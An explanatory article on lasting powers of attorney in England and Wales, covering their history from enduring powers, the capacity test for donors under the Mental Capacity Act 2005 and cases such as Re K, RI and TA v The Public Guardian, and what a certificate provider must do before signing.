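# Lasting powers of attorney in England and Wales: certificate providers, registration and their bearing on grants of authority to AI

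## What a lasting power of attorney is and why the law requires safeguards

A lasting power of attorney (LPA) is a legal document in which an adult in England or Wales chooses someone to make decisions for them, including after they lose the mental capacity to decide for themselves. The person who grants the power is the donor, and the person who receives it is the attorney. An attorney need not be legally qualified. The Law Commission, the official law-reform body, noted in *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision-Making* (1993) that many attorneys are close relatives of the donor. LPAs are made under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which calls the attorney the "donee". Under the Act, capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at the time it arises, so a person may have capacity for one decision but not another.

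LPAs exist because, at common law (law made by judges rather than Parliament), an ordinary power of attorney ends when the donor loses capacity, which is when many people need it most. An ordinary power makes the attorney the donor's agent, who can sign, sell or pay in the donor's name. This is useful to someone who is abroad or cannot get to the bank. The Law Reform Commission of Hong Kong's *Enduring Powers of Attorney* (2008) explains that an agent can do only those legal acts that the principal could do, so the agent's authority ends once the principal can no longer do them. The same report quotes British Columbia's law reformers on the result. An elderly client who feels her mind weakening asks a solicitor for a power of attorney, and the solicitor has to explain that it would end just when she wanted it to start.

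The rule was harsh, but it prevented agents from continuing to act for principals who could not watch them. The donor of an ordinary power can read the bank statements, change the instructions or revoke the power. A donor who has lost capacity may be able to do none of this. Under section 13 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the donor may revoke an LPA at any time "when he has capacity to do so", so a donor who loses that capacity also loses the right to revoke. The attorney may by then control the donor's home and savings. Other people can step in, but only if they find out that something is wrong. Any power that outlasts capacity therefore needs some substitute for the donor's own supervision, and much of the history of this area is an argument about whether that substitute should apply when the document is signed, when the donor loses capacity, or later.

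### The two kinds of LPA

The Law Society's *LPA practice note* (2022) identifies two prescribed forms: LP1F, for property and financial affairs, and LP1H, for health and welfare. A donor may make either or both. LP1F can cover bank accounts, bills, investments and the sale of a house, while LP1H can cover where the donor lives, their daily care and their medical treatment.

The two types of LPA differ in when the attorney may use them. Neither gives any authority before registration. After that, a property and financial affairs LPA can work like an ordinary power of attorney while the donor still has capacity, if the donor has allowed this, and it continues after the donor loses capacity. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* describe both uses. A health and welfare attorney may make a decision only when the donor lacks capacity to make it, or when the attorney reasonably believes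 that the donor does.

In 1993 the Law Commission saw a case for letting people delegate personal decisions even while they had the capacity to make them. It said there was "nothing inherently shocking" in someone tired, ill or lazy asking another person to decide. It also warned that if attorneys could act only when the donor lacked capacity, they would have to assess the donor's capacity before every act. The Scottish Law Commission preferred that restriction, and Parliament adopted it for England and Wales. The wording of the law eases the problem of repeated assessment, because an attorney who reasonably but wrongly believes that the donor lacks capacity still has authority.

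The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* also limits who can serve. An individual attorney must be at least 18. A trust corporation (a company authorised to act as trustee) can be an attorney for property and financial affairs, but a bankrupt person cannot. A donor who appoints several attorneys can require them to act jointly, so that all must agree, or let them act "jointly and severally", so that any one of them can act alone. If the document does not specify, they must act jointly. An attorney cannot choose a successor, but the donor can name a replacement in advance.

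### What the attorney must do

Every attorney's authority is subject to the general principles in section 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the duty in section 4 to act in the donor's best interests, and any conditions or restrictions that the donor wrote into the document. The principles require the attorney to assume that the donor has capacity until someone establishes otherwise, and to help the donor decide before concluding that they cannot. The attorney must not treat an unwise decision as proof of incapacity, and must consider whether a less restrictive course would serve the same purpose.

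The "best interests" test is mainly a procedure. The attorney has to consider whether the donor is likely to regain capacity, involve the donor as far as practicable, and take account of the donor's past and present wishes, beliefs and values. The attorney must also consult carers and anyone the donor named for consultation, where practicable and appropriate. An attorney who has done all this and reasonably believes the decision is in the donor's best interests has complied, even if the decision turns out badly.

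A property attorney may give presents on customary occasions, such as birthdays and weddings, and donate to charities the donor supported or might have been expected to support, but the amounts must be reasonable given the size of the estate. A health and welfare attorney may refuse life-sustaining treatment only if the document expressly grants that power. Either kind of attorney may restrain the donor only to prevent harm, and only in proportion to the danger.

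### The Public Guardian, the court and deputies

The Office of the Public Guardian (OPG), an agency of the Ministry of Justice, supports the Public Guardian, a post that the 2005 Act created. The Ministry's *Transforming the Services of the Office of the Public Guardian* puts registering LPAs first among the OPG's purposes. The OPG also investigates concerns about attorneys.

Disputes go to the Court of Protection. An older body of that name dealt only with property and money, while the Family Division of the High Court handled welfare and medical questions. The 2005 Act combined the two jurisdictions in a new court, as *The Mental Capacity Act and the new Court of Protection* explains. The new court can decide whether a person has capacity and whether an LPA is valid. According to the Legal Action Group, a legal publisher, it can also give directions, remove one attorney while leaving the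 others in place, and require accounts from an attorney when the donor can no longer ask for them.

If a person loses capacity without having made an LPA, the court can make a single decision for them or appoint a deputy to make ongoing decisions. Under section 16 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the court should prefer the single decision and keep any deputy's powers as narrow and brief as is reasonably practicable. The court may also require the deputy to give security against loss and report to the Public Guardian. Attorneys do not routinely face these requirements. The donor's choice of attorney replaces most of the supervision a deputy would have, which is defensible only if the donor understood the choice and made it freely.

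### From 1971 to 2007

The Powers of Attorney Act 1971 kept the common-law rule that a power of attorney ends when the donor loses mental capacity. Section 5 protects attorneys, and people dealing with them, such as buyers, if they act without knowing that the power has ended. The Act did not help a donor who wanted the power to continue.

By the early 1980s lawyers widely saw the rule as a defect, according to the judgment in *J, Re (Enduring Power of Attorney)*. The Law Commission proposed a change in its 1983 report *The Incapacitated Principal*, and Parliament responded with the Enduring Powers of Attorney Act 1985. From March 1986 a donor could make an enduring power of attorney (EPA), which covered only property and financial affairs and remained valid if the donor lost capacity.

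Enduring powers of attorney (EPAs) had safeguards. The donor had to use a prescribed form with explanatory notes and certify having read them, and donor and attorney each signed before a witness. The attorney could then act at once, without registering the power. The main protection came later, when the attorney had reason to believe that the donor was becoming mentally incapable. The attorney then had to notify the donor and certain relatives and apply to the Court of Protection for registration. Relatives had five weeks to object, and one ground for objecting was that the donor had already lacked capacity when signing. The court could also call for accounts, but a ministerial answer in Hansard (1998) shows that this was discretionary.

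EPAs lacked any independent check on the donor's understanding at the time of signing. The later check, registration, depended on the attorney, the one person with a motive to avoid it. Many respondents to the Law Commission argued that the duty to register burdened conscientious attorneys, who would have behaved well anyway, while a dishonest attorney could carry on using a document that had been valid from the start. The court did not usually ask for independent medical evidence when it registered an EPA. Donors could also complete the form without much thought, and 98.4 per cent of the EPAs that reached the court gave the attorney general authority over all the donor's property and affairs. A donor could even sign a valid EPA on the same day that the attorney began the registration process on the ground of incapacity. Stephen Cretney and colleagues, whose 1991 research for the Lord Chancellor's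 Department the Commission cited, found "no clear indication of what registration is designed to achieve". These criticisms mainly concern the scheme's design and do not measure how often attorneys abused it.

Concerns beyond EPAs led to the Commission's review. According to its project page for *Mental Incapacity*, the Law Society had pressed for reform since 1986. In 1989 the case of *Re F* drew public attention to the lack of any procedure, even in court, for making a medical decision on behalf of an adult who could not make it. The review therefore covered personal and medical decisions as well as financial ones, and powers of attorney were one part of it.

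In its 1993 consultation paper, the Law Commission proposed protecting donors earlier, at the moment of signing. A solicitor and a doctor would each certify that they had recently seen the donor and explained the document, and that the donor appeared to understand it. The donor would also name at least two people to receive copies, and the attorney could not act until those people had acknowledged receiving them. Registration would no longer be required. The Commission argued that the donor's capacity when making the grant matters much more than the later loss of capacity, which is what the donor is planning for.

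Two years later the Law Commission dropped its proposal for a certificate. Its final report, *Mental incapacity* (1995), recommended a "continuing power of attorney" that would cover welfare and health care as well as finance. In the passage on certification, which the Law Reform Commission of Hong Kong reproduces, the Law Commission said that most of those consulted had disliked the idea. Many foresaw practical difficulties and extra costs for donors, especially if every case needed both a doctor and a lawyer. The Law Commission added that the certificate had followed from its plan to abolish registration, which it no longer wished to do.

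Hong Kong's experience suggests that the worry about cost was justified. From 1997 its law required a solicitor and a doctor to be present together when the donor signed. By December 2007 the authorities had registered 21 such powers in ten years, while England and Wales, with roughly eight times the population, registered 19,480 EPAs in 2006 alone. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the requirement, because both systems registered a power only when the donor was losing capacity, and few donors in a new scheme have reached that point. Still, the Law Society of Hong Kong called the double requirement "a major deterrent", and it very likely contributed to the low numbers.

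The Ministry of Justice's *Memorandum to the Justice Select Committee* traces the Mental Capacity Act to the 1995 report, but Parliament departed from that report by requiring both a certificate and registration. The Act received royal assent on 7 April 2005 and came fully into force on 1 October 2007. Nobody has been able to make a new EPA since then, though existing ones remain valid. The Law Commission's papers give an argument for certifying the donor's understanding, but they do not explain why a certificate should be required as well as registration. The Commission had treated the two as alternatives, and its last recommendation was to do without the certificate.

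The finished scheme answers the objections on each side, whatever Parliament's reasons were. The certificate need not come from both a doctor and a solicitor, which removes much of the cost that consultees feared. The power must now be registered before it is used, so a dishonest attorney can no longer profit by delaying registration. The certificate requirement means that an independent person meets the donor while the donor can still refuse, and registration gives the OPG and other people a chance to object before the attorney acts. A document that fails to meet the Act's requirements confers no authority.

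### How a donor makes an LPA today

The donor completes form LP1F or LP1H, naming the attorneys and setting any limits on what they may do, and signs it before a witness. An independent person, the certificate provider, then signs a statement that in their opinion the donor understands the power and nobody is using fraud or undue pressure to obtain it. Each attorney then signs before a witness. The donor or an attorney notifies anyone the donor named for that purpose, then applies to the OPG for registration. The OPG checks the papers, allows time for objections and registers the LPA if it finds no obstacle. The attorney can then use a property and financial affairs LPA immediately if the donor has allowed that, but can use a health and welfare LPA only when the donor cannot make the decision.

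## What the donor has to understand

Under section 9 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an LPA does not exist unless the donor has reached 18 and "has capacity to execute it" at the time of signing. The Act sets out a general test of capacity in sections 1 to 3 but does not list what a donor needs to know, so judges have had to work out what the test means for someone granting a power of attorney.

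### The capacity test

The principles in section 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which attorneys must follow later, also protect the donor at the time of signing. The donor is presumed to have capacity, must be given all practicable help before being treated as unable to decide, and does not lack capacity merely because a decision is unwise. Choosing an unreliable nephew over a careful daughter may be a mistake, but it does not by itself show incapacity. Under section 2, any question about whether the donor lacks capacity is decided on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not).

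Under section 2, a person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, whether permanent or temporary, makes them unable to decide the matter. Age, appearance or a diagnosis is not enough to establish this. Someone who fails to understand the form because she is in a hurry does not lack capacity in this sense, since nothing is wrong with her mind or brain.

Section 3 defines inability to decide. A person must be able to do four things, and failing at any one of them is enough:

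- understand the relevant information, if necessary through an explanation in simple language or with visual aids;
- retain it, though a short period will do;
- use or weigh it in reaching the decision;
- communicate the decision by any means, including sign language.

The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of not deciding. The donor should therefore also be able to understand that the court may choose a deputy for a person who makes no LPA and later loses capacity. Using or weighing information is probably the hardest of the four abilities to observe, since illness can leave a person able to repeat an explanation accurately but unable to use it in deciding whether to sign.

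### Granting powers one could not use oneself

The leading case predates the Act and concerns EPAs. In *Re K (Enduring Powers of Attorney), In re F* (1988), the Master of the Court of Protection had refused to register an EPA. The donor could understand what the power was, but when she signed it a mental disorder already prevented her from managing her property and affairs. In the High Court, Hoffmann J allowed the appeal.

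He distinguished granting a power from doing the things it allows. The grant's validity depended on whether the donor "understood its nature and effect", not on whether she could have done everything the attorney might do. A woman may know that her rents need collecting and her roof needs mending, but that she can no longer deal with either, and sensibly hand both jobs to someone else. A stricter rule would take away people's right to choose an attorney at about the time they notice they need one.

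Hoffmann J then considered how much the donor has to understand. One could not expect a donor to "pass an examination" on the 1985 Act, in the passage that Today's Wills and Probate's *Court makes judgment on capacity required to execute an LPA* (2022) quotes. It would not be enough, though, if the donor realised only that the document gave "Cousin William power to look after his property". Between these extremes he adopted a summary by counsel for the Official Solicitor, a public lawyer who acts for people who lack capacity. The donor of an EPA should understand four points:

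1. The attorney will be able to take over the donor's affairs completely, if the power is in those terms.
2. The attorney will generally be able to do whatever the donor could have done with the property, again if the terms allow it.
3. The authority carries on if the donor is, or later becomes, mentally incapable.
4. Once the donor is mentally incapable, nobody can revoke the power unless the court confirms the revocation.

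All four matters concern the donor's loss of control, and none requires the donor to understand an investment or a tax return. A donor who knows only that Cousin William will look after things does not understand how much William can do, for how long, or how hard it will be to stop him. Hoffmann J said that someone should ordinarily explain these matters to the donor and that the evidence should show the donor had understood them, but he did not insist on a form of words.

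One objection to a low threshold of capacity is that a donor who cannot manage her property cannot supervise the person managing it, so the attorney acts unwatched from the first day. Hoffmann J, quoted in *In the Matter of JG* (Humphreys, 2026), answered that the legislation "hedged about" the power with protection for the donor, so a high standard of capacity was unnecessary. This argument supports a low threshold only to the extent that the protections work, and under the 1985 Act the main one, registration, depended on the attorney applying for it.

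*JG* is a recent and rather extreme application of the rule. It comes from Northern Ireland, where the LPA provisions are still not in force and people still make EPAs. JG, a man of 30 with cerebral palsy and a learning disability, had received more than £3.2 million in damages for medical negligence. The court had already found him incapable of managing his property and had appointed controllers, the local counterpart of deputies. He wanted his mother and a law firm's trust company to act as his attorneys instead, mainly to get at his money more easily. Delays in obtaining funds had, for example, put his swimming pool out of use for two years.

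The Master refused to register the EPA, partly because registration would end the court's close supervision of the money. On appeal, Humphreys ordered registration. Two medical experts had taken JG through Hoffmann J's four points and found that he understood them, which established his capacity. The Official Solicitor's lawyers argued, at a very late stage, that registration also had to be in JG's best interests. The judge found no authority for such a test, although he thought registration would have met it. He added that the attorneys owed fiduciary duties (legal duties of loyalty) and that the court could still demand their accounts. His decision does not bind courts in England and Wales, but it applies the principle they relied on before 2007.

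### From EPAs to LPAs

Hoffmann J's first three points fit a property and financial affairs LPA with little change. Schedule 1 to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* now requires donors to state the third in the document itself, by saying that they intend the attorney to have authority after they lose capacity. The fourth does not fit, because donors of an LPA can revoke it without a court's confirmation while they have capacity to do so. LPA donors also face rules that EPA donors did not, such as the rule that the attorney cannot act at all before registration.

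For years there was little case law on what this meant for LPAs. Senior Judge Lush of the Court of Protection set out the law in 2010, in a case about an application to cancel a registration. The case went unreported, but Mental Health Law Online's *Re Collis (2010) COP 27/10/10* summarises it. The fullest guidance came in June 2022, when Poole J decided *The Public Guardian v RI*.

The donor, RD, had a learning disability and chronic schizophrenia and lived with his mother. In December 2009 his mother consulted a legal executive at a solicitors' firm about her will and about protecting RD after her death. Elliot, who was counsel for the Public Guardian, writes in *Approach to retrospective determinations of LPA capacity clarified* that the legal executive recommended an LPA. RD came to the office some days later at his mother's request. The legal executive interviewed him in private and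 acted as certificate provider, and RD signed an LPA appointing his mother and two brothers. Today's Wills and Probate reports that, over coffee afterwards, RD said he had just signed some very important papers so that his family could look after his money. On its own, that remark shows roughly the Cousin William level of understanding.

The mother died in 2015 and RD moved into a care home. In 2019 its manager raised concerns about his finances with the OPG, after the attorneys apparently refused to pay for a holiday in Blackpool. WTLR's law report, *The Public Guardian v RI & ors* (2022), records that nobody alleged fraud or misconduct, but the investigation raised the question of RD's capacity. A consultant psychiatrist, Dr Ntanda, found that RD could not now make or revoke an LPA, and thought it most likely that he could not have made one in 2009, because his impairment was lifelong and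 unlikely to have changed. According to a passage quoted in the magazine Community Living, RD did not understand what authority an LPA gave, but he did not want his revoked.

RD's family replied that the legal executive had judged RD capable and that RD had declined since. They could not prove what had happened at the interview, because the firm had closed and nobody could trace the legal executive. The only remaining record was a general statement on the form about the legal executive's long experience with powers of attorney.

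To decide the case, Poole J had to settle what information was relevant to making an LPA. He largely adopted the list that counsel for the Public Guardian proposed. The table shows it alongside Hoffmann J's four points.

| Matter | EPA: Hoffmann J, 1988 | LPA: Poole J, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of the power | Complete authority, and in general anything the donor could do with the property, if the terms allow | The effect of the LPA, the scope of the attorneys' powers and the assets they can deal with |
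| Legal limits on the attorney | Not listed | The 2005 Act restricts how attorneys use their powers |
| Timing | Authority continues after incapacity | When the attorneys can use their powers |
| Revocation | Needs the court's confirmation once the donor is incapable | The donor can revoke while having capacity to do so |
| The people | Not listed | Who the attorneys are |
| Reasons | Not listed | The pros and cons of making this LPA and of not making it |

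The last row is the largest addition, and it follows from the Act's reference to foreseeable consequences. WTLR reports Poole J as saying that donors should also be able to understand why they want an LPA and why they chose these attorneys. The longer list need not make the test much harder. Poole J warned against setting the bar too high, and said a donor could miss some provisions or possible consequences and still be capable of understanding a suitable explanation.

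Poole J found that RD did not meet even that standard in 2009, because he could not understand, retain, use or weigh the relevant information. The LPA had therefore never conferred any authority, although it had been registered for years, and the judge directed the Public Guardian to cancel the registration. RD's brothers were not liable for what they had done under it, because section 14 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* protects attorneys who do not know that a registered LPA is invalid, and people who deal with them and are also unaware. An independent deputy was to take over RD's finances.

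39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2022), a commentary from a set of barristers, notes that *RI* left open whether a person can have capacity to make an LPA without capacity for every decision the LPA covers. It considers the judgment consistent with the view that a person can. Section 2 of the 2005 Act seems to favour that view as well, because it tests capacity for one matter at a time. *RI* concerned only property and money, but the law firm Hill Dickinson's *Capacity to execute a Lasting Power of Attorney (LPA)* suggests that the same principles are likely to govern health and welfare LPAs. If so, a donor who cannot weigh the risks of an operation may still be able to choose who will make that decision for her.

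### Who has to prove it

Poole J put the burden of proof on the Public Guardian, who was alleging that RD had lacked capacity. This did not affect the result, because the evidence was strong enough to displace the presumption of capacity. But the burden could decide a case in which no notes survive and the other evidence is evenly balanced. The LPA would then stand only if the burden were on the objector rather than the attorney.

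39 Essex Chambers doubt that the 2005 Act settles the matter. Section 1 is in the present tense (a person "must be assumed to have capacity"), and its rule about giving practicable help makes no sense for a decision taken more than twelve years earlier. Section 22, under which the court rules on whether an LPA is valid, does not mention a burden of proof. In a Court of Appeal decision on EPAs, *In Re W (Enduring Power of Attorney)* (2001), the burden stayed with the objectors even after they had produced evidence of incapacity, but that decision depended on the wording of the 1985 Act.

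Other areas of law differ on who has to prove capacity. In contract, the burden is conventionally on the person alleging incapacity. With wills and lifetime gifts, the court also first presumes capacity, but once someone raises a proper doubt, the person relying on the document has to prove capacity. Lush argued for some flexibility of this kind in evidence to a parliamentary committee in 2003, which 39 Essex Chambers quote. If a woman of 85 with vascular dementia gives a door-to-door salesman a cheque for £5,000, he wrote, the salesman should have to prove that she understood what she was doing. Yet in *Re Collis*, seven years later, Lush left the burden on the person alleging incapacity.

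If the burden shifted, a dishonest attorney would find it harder to rely on the presumption. Honest families who kept no records would also be at risk, and RD's brothers had none through no fault of their own. 39 Essex Chambers knew of no reported case under the 2005 Act that had examined the question, so Poole J's approach is the rule for now, though a later decision could displace it.

### Ability, understanding and foresight

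English law requires the donor of an LPA to be able to understand it and to actually understand the particular document, but not to know how the attorney will behave. People may mean any of these three things when they say that a donor "understood" an LPA.

Section 9 and the capacity test require the donor to be able to understand the LPA. The certificate requires actual understanding, because the certificate provider must give an opinion that the donor understands the purpose of the LPA and the scope of the authority. A donor can meet one requirement without meeting the other. 39 Essex Chambers note that a donor might understand an LPA and still lack capacity, because he could not use or weigh the consequences of making one. Equally, many capable people sign things they have not understood.

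For example, a woman with early dementia is confused most afternoons. One morning she explains that her daughter will be able to run her bank accounts and sell her house, that this will continue if she gets worse, and that she can cancel the arrangement while she is still well enough to decide to. She says she prefers this to having the court choose someone. If she signs that morning, she very likely has capacity, even if she has forgotten the conversation by the evening. On Hoffmann J's reasoning, it does not matter that she cannot manage the accounts herself. The duty to give practicable help is a good reason to hold the conversation in the morning.

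The difficulty in her case will be finding evidence of her capacity when she signed. The law firm Kingsley Napley warns that fluctuating capacity can make it uncertain whether a donor validly executed an LPA. Dr Ntanda could reason back from 2019 to 2009 because RD's impairment was static, but a later examination of this woman would reveal much less about her capacity on the day. A careful note made at the time may be the best evidence available. Even expert assessments need to be treated with care. In *JG*, the same doctor found that the donor lacked capacity in April 2024 but had it in October, and her second report did not mention the first. The donor may have learned a good deal in those six months, as the doctor had thought possible, but Humphreys still called the discordance unsatisfactory.

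A donor can have capacity and still sign the form without reading it. Suppose a company director signs at the kitchen table because his wife says the form is routine. He could have understood every line, so he has capacity, and nobody can later attack the LPA on the ground that he lacked it. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *LPAs* reports that Lieven J made this point in *TA v The Public Guardian* (2023) and treated the certificate as the safeguard against such uninformed signing. The form also offers some protection, because the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires the donor to state that he has read the prescribed information or had someone read it to him, but a donor who signs without reading will sign that statement too.

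Reading is only a means to understanding. A donor with poor eyesight may understand the LPA thoroughly without reading it, because a solicitor has spent an hour explaining it. The director's problem is that he does not know what he has granted, and one conversation before he signed could have fixed this.

A conversation would do less for a donor who has read the form and can explain it, but misjudges her attorney. She may know that her son will be able to empty her savings account, and appoint him because she believes he never would. If he does empty it three years later, her LPA was still valid when she made it, because she understood the document and was wrong only about her son. It remains valid until someone revokes it or the court intervenes.

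The Act counts reasonably foreseeable consequences as relevant information, and theft by a relative is foreseeable in a general way. The donor therefore has to be able to understand and weigh the risk that the power is wide enough for a dishonest attorney to misuse, and that she may be unable to stop him later. She does not have to estimate that risk correctly. If she did, nobody could know whether an LPA was valid until the attorney had finished using it, and a bank could not safely rely on one in the meantime. The test would also become a judgment on whether her choice was wise, and under section 1 an unwise choice is not a sufficient reason for finding incapacity.

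Her case is harder if the son has already stolen from her once, relatives have shown her the bank statements, and dementia prevents her from connecting the statements with the decision to appoint him. Her mistake about his character is then a sign that she cannot use or weigh relevant information, and she may lack capacity. If instead her mind is sound and she has decided to forgive him, the choice is hers.

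## What the certificate says and what must lie behind it

The Act leaves it to the certificate provider to find out, before the attorney can act, what the donor thinks she is signing and whether she wants to. Paragraph 2(1)(e) of Schedule 1 to the 2005 Act, which Mental Capacity Law and Policy quotes in full, requires the LPA to include this person's certificate. The certificate gives an opinion on three matters as they stand when the donor signs:

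- (i) the donor understands the LPA's purpose and how much authority it gives (its "scope");
- (ii) nobody is using fraud or undue pressure to get the donor to make an LPA;
- (iii) nothing else would prevent the document from creating one.

The certificate provider does not guarantee that any of this is true, and offers no view on how the attorney will behave later. *Who can be an LPA Certificate Provider?*, a guide for donors, quotes the printed form's still more cautious wording, in which the provider certifies the three matters "as far as I am aware". The courts have since rejected a reading of those words that would let a provider who had asked the donor nothing sign honestly because she was aware of nothing wrong.

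### Understanding the purpose and the scope

A donor can understand the purpose of an LPA but not its scope, meaning which decisions this particular document lets the attorney make, from what date and within what limits. For example, a man may know that the LPA is there in case his memory fails, but still believe that his son will only be able to pay the gas bill, when the son could also sell the house.

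The paragraph does not mention who the attorneys are. In Parklane Plowden's *TA v the Public Guardian and duties of a Certificate Provider* (2024), the barrister who represented the Public Guardian in that case reports arguing that the certificate also covers whether the donor understands who the attorney is. That must be right, because a donor who is mistaken about who will hold the authority has not understood what she is conferring. The Act does not require her to have good reasons for choosing that person, but a donor who can give reasons of her own has probably thought about the choice.

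The word "capacity" does not appear in the paragraph either. Mental Capacity Law and Policy observes that Lieven J in *TA* and Poole J in *RI* both seem to have assumed that the certificate provider considers it, and a 2023 attempt to put the point beyond doubt failed. The third limb arguably covers capacity already, because a lack of capacity would prevent a person from creating an LPA.

The best evidence of understanding is the donor's own explanation. Stone King's *Client's Guide to Acting as a Certificate Provider* (2012), a law firm's guide to an older version of the form, advises against relying on yes-or-no answers and warns that good social or language skills do not necessarily show capacity for a specific decision. Many people with early dementia can chat happily about their grandchildren and agree with whatever a visitor proposes, so a pleasant conversation is poor evidence unless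 the donor had to explain something.

### Fraud and undue pressure

Fraud here means deceiving the donor into making the LPA, for example by telling her that the form is a benefit application, or that it names both her sons when it names only one. Because the fraud or pressure must induce the grant, this part of the certificate does not cover an attorney's later dishonesty.

The Act does not define undue pressure. The word "undue" implies that the donor may come under some pressure and still choose freely. The law firm Stone King suggests asking whether the pressure is "excessive or greater than the circumstances warrant". This is not a court's test, and it is close to circular, but it directs attention to the circumstances. A wife whose husband faces brain surgery on Monday may press him hard to sign this week, and the operation justifies her urgency. A nephew who invents a deadline has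 no such excuse and may also be committing fraud.

Advice is the easiest to distinguish from undue pressure. A solicitor who recommends an LPA, and explains how slow and expensive the alternative is, gives the donor information she can act on or ignore. Persuasion goes further, because the persuader wants a particular answer. A daughter may raise the subject every Sunday for two months until her mother agrees that she has a point. The choice is still the mother's if the arguments changed her mind, but probably not if she signed because her daughter had threatened to stop bringing the shopping. The daughter may have said much the same about the merits of LPAs in both cases. The difference is what the mother believed would happen if she refused.

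Family expectation is harder to judge, because nobody has to say anything. In some families the eldest son handles the money, and a widow appoints him without considering anyone else. Most donors choose under expectations of this kind, and treating them all as undue pressure would invalidate many ordinary LPAs. The paragraph also refers to pressure that "is being used", which suggests that someone has to be applying it. But a donor who privately wants to appoint her daughter, and names her son because she dreads a row, is close to being under undue pressure. If the son has let her know there will be a row, the pressure may be undue.

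A family can also influence the grant without any misconduct, as RD's mother did in *RI* by starting the process. Elliot concludes from this that certificate providers should record how they allowed for the influence of well-meaning relatives in leading a donor to sign. A donor who depends on his family for everything may find it hard to refuse even a kind suggestion.

To find evidence that the donor is not under undue pressure, the certificate provider needs to see her alone and know something of her background. According to Blake Morgan's *Lasting powers of attorney the important role of the certificate provider*, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, advised solicitors to take a "suitably detailed personal and financial history" before signing, and to insist on seeing the donor alone if necessary. The history helps because pressure often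 shows as a change that the donor cannot explain, such as dropping two of three attorneys. Even when seen alone, a frightened donor may say nothing against a son who is waiting to drive her home.

### Anything else that would prevent an LPA

The third limb concerns legal obstacles, for example that the donor is under 18, the proposed property attorney is bankrupt, or the donor has used the wrong form. The OPG's guide for donors, *Make and register your lasting power of attorney*, paraphrases the limb as "no other reason for concern", which is wider than the Act. A neighbour acting as certificate provider who knows that the proposed attorney gambles has a reason for concern, but she could truthfully certify the third limb because no rule stops a gambler from being an attorney. She would do better to ask whether the donor knows about the gambling, and she can always refuse to sign. *The role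 of a certificate provider for a lasting power of attorney* (2025), an article for nurses, advises them to decline if they still have doubts about capacity or influence.

A neighbour acting as certificate provider cannot be expected to know all the law on LPAs, and the form's "as far as I am aware" seems most reasonable here, but she can at least read the document. The OPG's guide requires the certificate provider to read sections 8 and 10, which contain the legal information and the certificate itself. She would not learn from these alone whom the donor has appointed or what limits the donor has set, so she could not sensibly certify the scope of the authority. Stone King tell certificate providers to read the donor's own entries too, including any restrictions.

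### TA v The Public Guardian

In *TA v The Public Guardian* (2023), a certificate provider signed after asking the donor a single question. The donor, KA, was 92 and had a daughter, TA, and two sons. According to Dunkley's *Importance Of The Duties Of The Certificate Provider When Executing A Lasting*, KA made an LPA in June 2019 appointing all three children as her property attorneys, and revoked it by deed in July 2020. In January 2021 she made a new LPA for property and financial affairs, and in April another for health and welfare, both naming TA as sole attorney. The OPG registered both.

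The certificate provider for both was X, a close friend of KA and formerly TA's mother-in-law. Hayes reports in *LPAs and the duties of a certificate provider* that TA and X's son had divorced but remained on good terms.

In September 2021 one of the sons, HC, instructed solicitors about revoking the LPAs and making new ones that appointed all three children. A solicitor visited KA and concluded that she lacked the capacity to make new LPAs. The OPG then investigated, and a judge suspended the existing LPAs in June 2022. During the investigation a visitor found that KA had no idea why TA was her only attorney. WTLR's *TA v The Public Guardian* (2024) notes that in December 2021 KA apparently wanted all three children to act together, and Hayes adds that KA thought they already did.

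KA's answers cannot establish what she believed when she signed the property LPA in January. She gave them most of a year later, when a solicitor had already found that she lacked capacity to make another LPA.

X's own account was more damaging. She told the OPG, "I just asked her if she was happy about it, and she was" (statement reproduced in Wyard, 2024, *Court of Protection Property and Affairs Update*). They had spoken on the phone, and X expected KA's partner had been in the room. KA had sounded cheerful and like her usual self, so X did not feel KA was under pressure. KA had not told X whom she wanted as attorneys or how they should act.

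The Public Guardian asked the Court of Protection to find the LPAs invalid. The application began with two grounds but proceeded only on the ground that X had not made the necessary checks of KA's understanding before certifying it. Her Honour Judge McCabe, sitting in Wolverhampton, agreed. She held that the paragraph calls for an opinion and "not merely the witnessing of a signature", so the certificate provider must take some steps to satisfy herself of each matter. The judge could not see how X might have done so without asking KA the kind of questions that the OPG's investigator later asked X. Judging by X's replies, these included whom KA wanted as attorneys and how she wanted them to act. The judge denied that she was imposing "some highly technical or supremely onerous duties". She thought it basic common sense that people should satisfy themselves that an opinion is reasonable before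 giving it.

### Why a signed form was not enough

TA appealed to Lieven J, arguing that the Act requires a certificate, that both LPAs contained one, and that the court should inquire no further. Mental Capacity Law and Policy calls the argument "perhaps slightly surprising", but it had some substance. Neither the Act nor its regulations tell a certificate provider what steps to take, so TA's lawyers said that how X satisfied herself was a matter for X. They argued that Judge McCabe had invented a requirement that the opinion be "valid", and that her approach undermined the presumption of capacity, since a donor who had capacity could lose her LPA because somebody else had been careless.

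A donor has little way of knowing whether her certificate provider has asked enough questions. By the time anyone looks into it, she may be unable to make another LPA, as the solicitor thought KA was, and the family may then need a deputy. A rule based only on the form would spare some blameless donors this outcome.

Lieven J dismissed the appeal in December 2023, reasoning first from the text. The Schedule requires a certificate stating that the provider holds an opinion on three specified matters, and a person who had never spoken to the donor, for example, might hold no such opinion. Section 22 of the Act lets the court determine whether an LPA has met the requirements for its creation, so the court may check whether the provider actually formed the opinion. If it could not, she said, the paragraph would become "a nonsense". Parklane Plowden had made the same point for the Public Guardian,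 that on TA's argument an LPA would be valid even if the certificate provider knew nothing of the donor's wishes, intentions or understanding.

Lieven J found that the presumption of capacity did not help TA, because the certificate also protects a donor who has capacity but has not read the document or is acting under pressure. She also rejected the idea that the court's power to set an LPA aside made the earlier check less important. The court can use that power only if somebody raises the problem, and often nobody will. The donor may have no other relatives, and the OPG may know nothing of the circumstances. In KA's case, a son with a solicitor raised the problem after the OPG had registered both documents.

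These reasons explain why the Act allows hardship to a capable donor whose certificate provider was lazy, though they do not remove that hardship. If a signature were enough, the donors with most to lose would be those whose attorneys had found someone willing to sign without asking questions, and those attorneys would be the least likely to complain.

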